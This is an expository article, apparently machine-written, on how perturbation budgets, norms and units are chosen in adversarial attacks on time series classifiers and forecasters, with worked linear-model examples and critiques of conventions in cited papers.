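# Norm-bounded perturbation budgets and imperceptibility in attacks on time series models

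## Time series models, adversarial perturbations and threat models

A time series is a sequence of numbers ordered in time, such as hourly temperatures, a heart trace or a house's power use each minute. Machine learning models use these sequences to produce labels and forecasts, which people then act on. For example, a power company buys electricity for tomorrow based on a model's demand forecast. Someone who can alter the model's input can therefore influence the decision. Researchers who study such attacks usually allow the attacker only small alterations, up to a fixed size called the *budget*, which represents the attacker's need to go unnoticed.

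### Classifiers and forecasters

A time series classifier takes a whole series as input and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) uses 85 public datasets, one of which contains electricity traces from British homes. Each trace has 720 readings, one every two minutes for a day, and the task is to identify whether it came from a kettle, a microwave or a toaster. The classifier might give these probabilities of 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07, and the user would take the most probable class, kettle, as the answer.

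A forecaster predicts future values, rather than a label, from the most recent stretch of readings, called the *window*. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, built forecasters for a single house from almost four years of meter data. Each model predicts one value of active power from a 14-hour window with seven numbers per hour (active power, reactive power, voltage, current and three sub-meter readings), or 98 numbers in total. The window moves forward one hour at a time, so each reading appears in 14 successive windows.

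A classifier's prediction stays correct until a wrong class scores higher than the true one. Forecast error instead increases gradually, and how much error counts as harm depends on what the user does with the forecast.

### What makes a perturbation adversarial

An attacker adds a perturbation δ, one number for each reading and channel, to the readings x that the model should have received, so the model receives x + δ. The perturbation is adversarial if somebody chose it to make the output wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a genuine one. They observe that much of the literature had narrowed the term to small changes to inputs that the model handles correctly. Perturbation budgets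 belong to this narrower sense, because the size of a change can be measured only against an original input.

Random noise added to x can be larger than an adversarial perturbation and still have almost no effect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested both on a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made the network misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

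Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the gap with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its output shifts by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its input. If no input may move by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The effects then add up to ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and the typical size of the effect grows only with the square root of n. For the 98 inputs of the household forecaster, if the weights were all of equal size, the coordinated change would shift the output by 98εm and a typical random one by about 10εm.

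Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the reasoning to apply. A one-step attack based on this reasoning gave one image network an error rate of 87%. There is weak evidence of the same effect in time series. Among the 85 datasets in Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' study, the one with the shortest series, 24 readings each, was the second hardest to attack, which they attributed to the attacker having fewer points to change.

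A sensor fault also adds a perturbation δ to the series. A thermometer that drifts or sticks may be wrong by far more than any budget would allow. But nobody chose the error for its effect on the model's output, so it points in the most harmful direction only by chance. This is one reason to run attacks even when no attacker is expected. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attack searches for the failure directly. If a strong attack finds no failure within the budget, that is good evidence that the model can handle faults of the same size, but it is no evidence about larger faults, such as a thermometer that is off by ten degrees.

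NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter a trained model's inputs at deployment, from poisoning attacks, which interfere with training. An adversarial perturbation is an evasion attack, so it changes one input and leaves the model as it was, whereas poisoning produces a different model. The distinction can be less clear for forecasters because many operators retrain on incoming readings, so an altered reading can distort both the current forecast and later versions of the model. Work on perturbation budgets generally ignores this overlap and treats the model as fixed.

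### Goal, knowledge and capability

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. Security researchers call this specification a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a proposed defence is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. It is trivially easy if, for example, the attacker may replace the whole input and so get any output the model can produce.

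The goal may be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attacker wants the output to be wrong and does not mind how. A targeted one wants a particular wrong output. In the coffee example of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, the attacker alters the light spectrum of cheap Robusta beans, which the classifier treats as a series, until the classifier labels them as the dearer Arabica. (With only two classes, any error is the one the attacker wants. With ten it would not be.)

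Forecasting models have no list of classes, so the target of an attack has to be a curve. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) attacks large forecasting models pretrained on data from many fields. It builds each target by multiplying the model's own clean forecast by a constant a and adding a term c(τ) that may vary with the time step τ. A negative a turns a rise into a fall. With a = 1 and a steadily growing c(τ), the target drifts further from the clean forecast at each step. In untargeted attacks, the attacker cannot know the true future values at the time of attack, so the paper's method pushes the output as far as possible from the clean forecast. This does not necessarily maximize the forecast's error, and could even reduce it if the clean forecast was poor.

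NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about its internals and may at most send it inputs and observe its outputs. Gray-box covers the range between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the trained parameters. White-box access lets the attacker compute which small change to each reading does the most harm.

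A model gets only limited protection from an attacker's ignorance of it. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues altered series to fool one network and then fed them to another of a different design, whose accuracy fell by 38.2% under one attack method and 42.8% under the other. Such transfer is a practical reason to test against a well-informed attacker. Another reason is the old cryptographic principle, adopted by Carlini and colleagues, that one should assume the enemy knows how the defence works.

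Capability is what the attacker can change, and the perturbation budget is one part of it. The budget is usually written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖δ‖ is a single number for the size of the whole perturbation δ, and ε is the largest size the threat model allows. A threat model should also specify which channels the attacker can change, how many readings, and when.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model for attacks on a model that forecasts household electricity one step ahead from streaming data. The attack is untargeted and aims to make the forecast error as large as possible. The attacker has white-box knowledge of the model and may add small, bounded perturbations to incoming data, but only at a limited fraction of time steps. The attacker cannot alter the model's parameters, the training data or the anomaly detector that monitors the inputs, and must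 act as readings arrive, without waiting for the full history. A test that used the same ε but gave the attacker the whole record would assume a different threat model.

### From images to time series

The first attacks on learned classifiers did not use a norm to keep changes invisible. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter. The spammer was limited by the need to keep the message readable.

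The study of small perturbations began in image classification, more out of curiosity than concern about security. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image. According to Biggio and Roli, the group was trying to visualise what networks had learned, and expected to see the background or the structure of the object change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. This was striking because the network gave different answers to two images that people could not tell apart.

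A year later Goodfellow and colleagues applied the limit to each pixel and justified it by the precision of digital images. These often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a sensible classifier should not respond to changes below the precision of its input. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit. The rule then spread into security work. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences shared the same setup, in which the attacker receives an example drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Biggio and Roli called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argued that minimal changes measure how sensitive a model is, whereas a real attacker would use the whole perturbation budget. Image researchers still study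 small perturbations in their own right, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests.

Time series researchers adopted the rule in its finished form. An attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier, tested on one simulated dataset, appeared in 2018. In February 2019, *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) proposed white-box and black-box attacks on both classical and deep classifiers. A month later, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran two image attacks on 85 datasets. A deep network's accuracy fell by an average of 43.2% under the simpler attack and 56.89% under the iterative one. Mode and Hoque applied the same two attacks to forecasting in 2020. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, describe these early adaptations as treating a time series like a one-dimensional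 image.

Time series research adopted the limit from image research without the reason behind it. Ismail Fawaz and his co-authors set ε to 0.1 "heuristically", following the image papers, and used that default for coffee spectra, engine noise and power demand. They did not base the value on the precision of a spectrometer or an electricity meter.

### Small, invisible, accepted and possible

Mode and Hoque wrote that their iterative attack was "stealthy, hard to detect" and often able to bypass detection algorithms because of its closeness to the original series. Such claims are common, but they combine properties that need separate evidence.

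Whether a perturbation is *small in norm* depends only on δ, and anyone with the two series can compute it. Whether it is *invisible to a person* depends on the viewer, the scale of the plot and whether the original is there for comparison. Norms are a poor guide to visibility even for images. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change but, for most images, is a large one in any of the usual norms. Whether a perturbation is *accepted by an automatic check* depends on the operator's rule and how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues keep their attacks small and also measure acceptance with a separate detector.

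*Physically possible* means that the process and the sensor could have produced the altered readings, and that the attacker could have put them there. Su and colleagues found a failure of this kind that is specific to forecasting. Earlier methods compute a new δ for each window, so they may raise the nine o'clock reading in one window and lower it in the next. Each window looks plausible by itself, but a historical record holds only one value for nine o'clock. Su and colleagues call such attacks physically unrealisable. That is correct if the attacker tampers with the meter or the stored data, but less clear if the attacker can alter each window separately on its way to the model. Whether an attack is realisable therefore depends on the capabilities the threat model gives the attacker.

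A change to a reading can be within the budget, imperceptible, accepted by the operator's check or physically plausible without being all four. Suppose a rooftop solar array has a peak output of 5 kW, the budget is 0.05 kW per reading, and the operator's check accepts anything from 0 to 5 kW. If an attacker raises the midnight reading from 0 to 0.02 kW, the change is within the budget, invisible on a plot of the day and accepted by the check, but panels produce nothing in the dark. When a cloud passes at noon and output drops from 4 kW to 1.5 kW, the change is fifty times the budget and obvious on the plot, but the check accepts it and such drops are common.

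## Norms of a perturbation and why L-infinity is the usual choice

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with several norms, and the choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. One norm lets the attacker change every reading slightly, while another lets the attacker put the whole change into a single spike.

### Four measures of size

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the general formula for the p-norm of a perturbation δ: ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where n is the number of values in the input. Setting p to 1 or 2, or letting it grow without limit, gives the three norms below, and the fourth measure is a count.

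- **L-infinity:** ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single reading. Every reading can move by up to ε at the same time, and none can move further.
- **L2:** ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The attacker can make one change of size ε, or move all n readings by ε/√n each, or choose something in between.
- **L1:** ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|. The attacker has a fixed total to spend, on one spike of size ε or on many changes that add up to ε.
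- **L0:** ‖δ‖₀ = the number of readings with δᵢ ≠ 0. The attacker can change only so many readings, but can change those by any amount.

Researchers call L0 a norm by custom. A true norm doubles when the perturbation doubles, whereas the count stays the same.

An L0 budget also depends on what counts as one change. Carlini and Wagner counted a colour pixel as one change even if all three of its colour values moved. The same choice arises for series with several channels. In Mode and Hoque's household window of 14 hours and seven channels, tampering with one hour alters up to seven of the 98 numbers, and tampering with one channel throughout alters 14. A threat model should therefore specify whether the budget counts single readings, time steps or channels.

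### A four-reading example

Suppose a forecaster predicts the next hour's temperature by multiplying the last four hourly readings, oldest first, by the weights w = (−0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 1.2) and adding the results. For readings of 18, 19, 20 and 21 °C, it predicts −1.8 + 3.8 − 6.0 + 25.2 = 21.2 °C.

To raise the forecast as much as possible within an L-infinity budget of 0.5 °C, an attacker moves each reading by the full 0.5 °C, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The resulting perturbation is a zigzag, (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The model receives 17.5, 19.5, 19.5 and 21.5 and predicts 22.1 °C, which is 0.9 °C higher than its original forecast. No other perturbation within the budget raises the forecast more, because each reading already contributes as much as it can.

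The zigzag has an L2 norm of 1.0 and an L1 norm of 2.0. Attackers with those budgets could use it too, but they have better options:

| Budget | Most damaging perturbation | Shift in the forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity of 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| L2 of 1.0 | (−0.080, 0.159, −0.239, 0.955) | 1.257 |
| L1 of 2.0 | (0, 0, 0, 2.0) | 2.4 |
| L0 of 1, no cap on size | (0, 0, 0, any value) | no limit |

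The damage rises down the table partly because of how the example matches the budgets. With four readings, every perturbation within the L-infinity budget of 0.5 is also within the L2 budget of 1.0, and every perturbation within the L2 budget is also within the L1 budget of 2.0. Each attacker therefore has more options than the one before. If all three budgets were 0.5, the order would reverse, with shifts of 0.9 for L-infinity, 0.628 for L2 and 0.6 for L1. Because the same ε allows different perturbations under different norms, a paper has to report both ε and the norm to specify a budget.

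### The dual-norm rule

The first three figures in the table are the largest shifts an attacker can cause in a linear model, each calculated as the budget times the dual norm of the weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, define the dual norm of w as the largest value that |w·x| can take when x has a norm of at most 1. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. The example's weights have an L1 norm of 1.8, an L2 norm of 1.257 and an L-infinity norm of 1.2, so the shifts are 0.5 × 1.8 for the L-infinity budget, 1.0 × 1.257 for the L2 budget and 2.0 × 1.2 for the L1 budget.

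*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) gives the rule for any p-norm and proves it with Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The inequality limits how much a perturbation δ can change the prediction, and for any weights w, some δ reaches that limit.

The shape of the worst perturbation depends on how the readings share the budget. Under L-infinity, changing one reading leaves the allowance for the others untouched, so every weight adds to the damage. Under L1, each degree of change to one reading leaves one less for the rest, so the attacker puts the whole change where the weight is largest. Under L2, each further change to the same reading uses more of the budget than the last, so the attacker does best by changing each reading in proportion to its weight. L0 without a cap on the size of each change has no worst perturbation, because the attacker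 can make the one permitted change as large as desired.

The damage to a forecast also depends on the error it already had. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the worst squared error is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)², where y is the true value and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. The attacker pushes the forecast further in the direction it is already wrong. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) shows the same for an L2 budget. If the true temperature is 21.0 °C, the clean forecast of 21.2 is off by 0.2, and the zigzag raises the error to 1.1. An attacker who does not know the true value might push the forecast down to 20.3 instead, making the error 0.7, still more than three times the original.

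The choice of norm can also change which of two models looks more robust. For example, one forecaster repeats the last reading, with weights (0, 0, 0, 1), and another smooths over recent hours, with weights (−0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4). An L-infinity budget of 0.5 allows a small change to every reading, which can shift the first forecast by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 0.6. An L1 budget of 2.0 allows the entire change to fall on one reading, which can shift the first forecast by up to 2.0 but the second by only 0.8.

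When defenders train a model on attacked data, the norm that limits the attack affects the weights the model learns. On medical records of 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that training a linear model against L-infinity attacks gave almost the same weights as the Lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. Training against L2 attacks resembled ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and shrinks them without setting them to zero. By the dual-norm rule, a model resists L-infinity attacks by keeping the sum of its absolute weights small, and it can do that while relying heavily on a few inputs.

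For a neural network, the rule holds only approximately, with the gradient of the loss near a given input taking the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, uses this gradient to perturb the input in the same way as the zigzag. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method, point out that it is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. On a logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s and 7s, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also warn that when a model has several outputs, one perturbation usually cannot be the worst for all of them. The same should apply to a forecaster that predicts 24 hours at once, since the change that most distorts the first hour may do little to the last.

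### The case for L-infinity

Su and colleagues call L-infinity the most commonly adopted norm. Several arguments support that choice, some about the attacker and some about the researcher's convenience.

An L-infinity budget has the same form as a sensor's tolerance. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C, its errors satisfy |δᵢ| ≤ 0.5 for every reading, whereas an L2 budget for a whole window doesn't correspond to any property of a single instrument. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) applied this idea at CERN in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*. Their classifier uses readings from two radiation monitors to help operators align crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. They modelled the electronic noise on each monitor as Gaussian and derived a separate L-infinity budget for each channel from the standard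 deviation of that noise.

But an L-infinity ball is an imperfect model of real noise. Gaussian noise has no hard limit, so with a budget of three standard deviations, about two of the 630 readings on each channel in Fink and colleagues' longest window would exceed it by chance. And while noise rarely comes near the limit, an attacker can hold every reading there at once. Fluctuations in the beam also move both monitors together, so Fink and colleagues added a shared component to the independent one. If each component can move each channel by up to 1 unit, a plain L-infinity budget of 2 would let one monitor rise by 2 while the other fell by 2, a gap of 4. In the structured version, the shared part cancels out of the difference, so the gap is at most 2. A per-sensor tolerance therefore describes independent errors well but errors with a common cause poorly.

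L-infinity also prevents the attacker from concentrating the change. Goodfellow (2018) argues for it on this ground in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. A robustness test assumes that the correct label stays the same after the perturbation, but an attacker who could put the whole budget into a few pixels could turn one digit into another. Among the handwritten digits he examined, a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart in the L2 norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 readable but had an L2 norm of 4.8, so the harmless noise was larger in L2 than the change of digit. In L-infinity, the noise was smaller, at 0.3 compared with at least 0.76 for any change of digit.

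Goodfellow adds that L-infinity is relevant mainly to recognising objects in images, and the argument is weaker for time series. Many time series labels depend on a level or a trend, which small changes to every reading can alter. Suppose a medicine must stay below 8 °C and a refrigerator log shows a steady 7.8 °C. Raising every reading by 0.3 °C gives 8.1 °C. The L-infinity norm of this change is small, but a classifier that changes its answer to "too warm" has labelled the altered log correctly.

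An L-infinity budget sets the same limit on each reading regardless of the series' length. If an attacker moves all T readings by ε, the L-infinity norm is ε but the L2 norm is ε√T. With ε = 0.1, the L2 norm is 0.49 for a series of 24 readings and 2.68 for one of 720. A fixed L2 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker move all 24 readings by 0.204 each, or all 720 by only 0.037 each, but it allows a single spike of 1.0 in either series. A researcher who tests one attack on datasets with different series lengths would have to adjust the L2 budget for each.

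The damage can still depend on length, because a longer window brings in more weights. Zhang and colleagues found that extending the input of large forecasting models from 128 to 512 readings, with half the readings open to attack, raised the forecast error more than sevenfold. Su and colleagues found the opposite, that longer inputs weakened their attacks. Both can happen because the effect depends on whether the model spreads its existing reliance over the extra readings or adds to it. For example, a linear forecaster that averages its last n readings gives each a weight of 1/n, so the weights add up to 1 for any n and a longer window makes it no easier to attack. A constant ε therefore makes the allowance per reading comparable across lengths, but not the total power of the attack.

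L-infinity also makes attacks easy to compute. Iterative attacks take a step that increases the damage and then return to the permitted set, which for L-infinity only requires clipping each entry. If a step produces (−0.2, 0.4, −0.6, 1.1) and the budget is 0.5, the attack cuts the last two entries to −0.5 and 0.5 and leaves the others alone. The advantage over L2 is small, though, and ease of computation is no evidence about what an attacker can do to a meter. The same perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.33, so dividing every entry by 1.33 brings it back to an L2 budget of 1.0. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) notes that the one-step attack also has an L2 version, the fast gradient method.

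The remaining argument for L-infinity is that a new attack or defence using a different norm would be hard to compare with earlier results. *Fre-CW* (2025) observes that current white-box attacks on forecasting use the fast gradient sign method and its iterative extension, projected gradient descent, which researchers usually run with an L-infinity limit. Su and colleagues chose L-infinity "following prior works".

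Papers can also present a convention with more confidence than their sources support. Alemany and Pissinou (2020), in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a network that recognises physical activities from body-motion and vital-sign data. They called the L-infinity ball an "optimal, natural notion" for adversarial perturbations and cited two papers on images, one of them by Carlini and Wagner, who had written that they "pass no judgement" on which metric is optimal. Alemany and Pissinou also explained the budget as a limit on the sum of all the changes, which would be an L1 budget, and concluded that trends would look identical even if every value changed. On a series of 720 readings, an L1 budget of 0.5 allows an average change of about 0.0007 per reading, while an L-infinity budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to every reading.

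Even careful papers are not fully comparable. Authors scale ε in different ways, so equal values need not mean equal changes in physical units. Theoretical work also often uses a different norm. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) uses L2, following earlier theoretical papers, but notes that empirical work often adopts L-infinity. An L2 guarantee can be converted to L-infinity, but the resulting bound shrinks as the series gets longer. If no perturbation with an L2 norm below 1.0 can change a model's answer, the guarantee covers L-infinity changes only up to 1/√T for a window of T readings, which is 0.1 when T is 100.

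Robustness measured in one norm also does not carry over to another. Goodfellow reports that a digit classifier trained against L-infinity attacks had withstood several months of public scrutiny, yet researchers could break it with L1-bounded changes. A field that tests only in L-infinity would miss such failures, even though its results would be consistent with one another.

### Limiting the number of changes as well as their size

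L-infinity places no limit on how many readings change. An attacker who tampers with a meter for one afternoon can alter a few hours of data, but the usual budget also lets the attacker alter the previous two weeks. L0 alone has the opposite fault, since it allows a temperature of 500 °C as long as few readings change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single norm is "insufficient" for time series and combine the two:

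S = {δ : ‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}

L is the number of readings in the input and r is the fraction that the attacker may alter. For a linear model, the largest possible change in the forecast under this joint budget is ε times the sum of the rL largest absolute weights. In the four-reading example with ε = 0.5, an attacker who may alter one reading can move the forecast by up to 0.6. The maximum rises to 0.75 with two readings, 0.85 with three and 0.9 with all four. Altering one reading achieves two thirds of the full effect because this model relies so much on the latest hour. In a model with four equal weights, it would achieve only a quarter.

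An attacker who changes fewer readings must change each one more to have the same effect. To achieve the full shift of 0.9 through the last reading alone, the attacker would have to move it by 0.75 instead of 0.5. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) found the same pattern in energy forecasting with models based on large language models. An attack that altered 40% of the time steps needed a larger change at each step to come close to the effect of an attack that altered all of them.

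For a linear model, the attacker picks the readings with the largest weights. For a neural network, the effect of changing one reading depends on the changes to the others, and there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 readings out of 128. Zhang and colleagues avoided this search by altering the last rL readings, because the models' gradients were generally largest near the start of the forecast. This suits an attacker who has only just gained access, but it may understate what an attacker who could alter any of the readings could do, especially since Moirai, one of their models, was also consistently sensitive at particular earlier positions.

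The live-stream attack of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also limits the number of altered time steps. The attacker waits for moments when the model is confident and the expected error is greatest. The attack increased the prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42 while acting at fewer than 10% of time steps. A test that limited only the size of the perturbation would not have shown how few interventions were enough.

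When a model uses several related series, the threat model can also restrict which of them the attacker may change. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who wants to mislead the forecast for one stock without trading in it, and so moves the prices of a few other stocks that the model also uses. The perturbation budget requires the attacker to leave the target series unchanged, alter at most κ of the other series, and move no single value by more than η. The cap η is included to avoid outlier detection. Because κ limits the number of whole series, altering one stock at every time step still counts as only one change towards κ.

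Finding the best perturbation under these rules is intractable, so they approximated it. Their method first computes a perturbation of all the series under the cap alone. It then adds up the absolute changes within each permitted series, keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals and removes the rest. The ranking uses the size of a series' change as a proxy for how much the change matters. If most of the changes have reached the cap, the totals are nearly equal and the ranking poorly indicates which changes matter most.

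They also proposed a random version that draws a new set of series each time, to make the attack harder to detect. It keeps the number of altered series to κ only on average, so any one draw may exceed κ. They show how to tighten this constraint with Markov's inequality. For example, if the attack alters one series on average, it alters no more than five with a probability of at least 80%. Comparisons of the two versions should account for κ being a maximum in one and a mean in the other.

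### Order and timing

None of these budgets depends on the order of the changes. In the four-reading example, a constant offset of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has the same L-infinity, L2, L1 and L0 values as the zigzag. The offset looks like the error of a badly calibrated thermometer and moves the forecast by 0.5, while the zigzag reverses direction every hour and moves it by 0.9. Either smoothness or bounded variation would distinguish the two, and *GENADA* (2026) reports that recent work on attacks on time series classifiers has begun to assess both as well as the norm.

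Norms can also count a small delay as a large change, because they compare each reading with the original reading at the same position. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, give an example in which a slight shift in time raises the distance between two series from 0.2 to 1.4, and argue that p-norms are unsuitable for time series in general. They prefer *dynamic time warping*, which pairs up the readings of two series in order, lets one reading match several neighbouring readings in the other, and takes the pairing with the smallest total difference. Suppose a household's load is 1, 3, 1 and 1 kW over four hours, and an attacker delays the peak by an hour to give 1, 1, 3 and 1. The L-infinity norm of the change is 2 kW, the full height of the peak above the base load, but the warping distance is zero.

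That suits tasks in which the time of an event does not matter, such as recognising a kettle, but it suits forecasting much less. If the example's forecaster received these loads instead of temperatures, the delay would cut its forecast from 1.4 to 0.4 kW while using none of a budget based on warping distance.

The proposed alternative still relies on norms. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues prove that an anomaly detector's decision stays the same for every series within a certain warping distance, but they derive this from a guarantee in an L2 ball. The ball has to be large enough to include the changes that leave the warping distance at zero. For the household load, with shifts of up to one hour, its radius would have to exceed 3.46 kW before the method could certify any warping distance above zero.

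## The size and units of the budget

The norm determines which shapes of perturbation an attacker can use, and ε determines how large they can be. Readers can't interpret a value such as ε = 0.1 unless the paper gives its unit. For temperature data, it could mean a tenth of a degree, a tenth of a standard deviation or a tenth of each reading, which are very different limits.

Suppose a weather station records temperatures of 0, 6, 14 and 8 °C over a spring day. Their mean is 7 °C, their standard deviation is 5 °C, and their range is 14 °C. The table shows how far ε = 0.1 lets an attacker move each reading under five conventions. The last column applies each convention to the same temperatures in Fahrenheit (32, 42.8, 57.2 and 46.4 °F) and converts the result back to Celsius.

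| Unit of ε | Allowed change (°C) | Same rule on Fahrenheit data (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| The data's own unit | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Standard deviation of the window | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Range of the data | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The reading itself | 0, 0.6, 1.4, 0.8 | 1.8, 2.4, 3.2, 2.6 |
| Variance of the window | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Only budgets scaled to the standard deviation or the range allow the same attack in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A fixed number of degrees allows a smaller change in Fahrenheit because a Fahrenheit degree is smaller, but this does no harm if the paper states the unit. Budgets based on a percentage or the variance have a more serious problem, because the strength of the attack depends on the temperature scale, which has nothing to do with the attacker.

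### Raw units, standard deviations and ranges

An engineer can compare a budget in raw units with a sensor's data sheet, but one number doesn't work for several channels. If a forecaster takes a house's power in kilowatts and its voltage in volts, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 kW, which might double the load of a sleeping household, and a change of 0.1 V, which is negligible on a 230 V supply. A threat model in raw units therefore needs a separate budget for each channel, |δ_{t,c}| ≤ ε_c, where t is the time step and c is the channel.

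Dividing each channel by its own standard deviation turns a single ε into a separate budget for each channel, proportional to that standard deviation. This assumes that larger changes can go undetected on channels that vary more. The assumption is reasonable if the defence is a person looking at a plot whose axis scales to fit the data, but less so if the defence depends on the instrument's accuracy, which may be the same however much the readings vary.

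If the standard deviation comes from the current window, the budget also changes as the window moves. If the next temperature is 8 °C, the window becomes 6, 14, 8 and 8. Its standard deviation drops from 5 to 3 °C, and the allowance for the 14 °C reading drops from 0.5 to 0.3 °C, although the reading itself is the same. An attacker who can store only one altered value for each hour must stay within the smaller limit. When the temperature barely changes within a window, the standard deviation is close to zero and the attacker can alter the readings only very slightly, even if the sensor's own noise is larger than the budget.

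Computing one scale for the whole series avoids this. *Fre-CW* uses ε = 0.25 on a series normalised this way. Its formula limits the L2 norm of the perturbation to ε, but its algorithm clips each reading to within ε of the original. In a window of 100 readings, clipping allows an L2 norm of up to 2.5, ten times the limit in the formula.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues scale their power data from 0 to 1, using the minimum and maximum of an initial buffer of readings, and test budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The size of each budget in kilowatts therefore depends on the lowest and highest readings in the buffer. If a house's load ran from 0.2 to 4.2 kW, an ε of 0.05 would allow changes of 0.2 kW. A single spike to 10.2 kW in the buffer would raise that to 0.5 kW for every later reading.

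### Percentages of the reading

Su and colleagues limit each change to a fraction of the original value, |p| ≤ ε·|v|, where v is the value of one variable at one time step and p is the change to it. They use ε = 0.1 in their main experiments and vary it from 0.05 to 0.20 in a sensitivity test.

A percentage budget prevents an attacker from changing a reading of zero and allows the largest changes at the peaks. This works well for a rooftop solar array because the attacker can't add power generation at midnight. It also suits instruments whose error grows with the reading, which is how manufacturers often specify electricity and flow meters. It makes little sense where zero is an ordinary value. A house with solar panels may import power in the morning and export it at noon, and a percentage budget would forbid any change at the moment when the net flow crosses zero. For temperature, the budget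 depends on the scale. A 10% budget allows no change to a reading of 0 °C, but if the same temperature is recorded as 273.15 K, it allows a change of about 27 degrees.

Forecasting researchers often standardise each channel before training, so that 0 stands for the average and 1 for one standard deviation above it. Taking a percentage of the standardised reading gives yet another set of limits. The four temperatures become −1.4, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.2, and a 10% budget allows changes of 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 °C. The attacker could not change the freezing reading before, but it is now one of the two with the largest allowed change, while the readings near the average can barely change.

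The update rule in Su and colleagues' paper multiplies each step by the reading itself, not by its absolute value. As written, the rule therefore reverses the step when the reading is negative, moving the attack in the direction that reduces the forecast error.

### Scaling by the variance

Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input to keep budgets consistent across series of different scales. But variance has squared units, so this has the opposite effect. Measured in standard deviations, the resulting budget is ε times the standard deviation, whose numerical value depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a household's load has a standard deviation of 0.5 kW. Its variance is 0.25, so ε = 1 allows a change of 0.25 kW, or half a standard deviation. In watts, the standard deviation is 500 and the variance is 250,000, so the same ε allows a change of 250,000 W, or 500 standard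 deviations.

The experiments probably did not work this way, since the paper's algorithm uses ε without scaling it. In the abstract of a December 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues refer to "normalized, sparsity-aware perturbation budgets", which could mean scaling by either the variance or the standard deviation.

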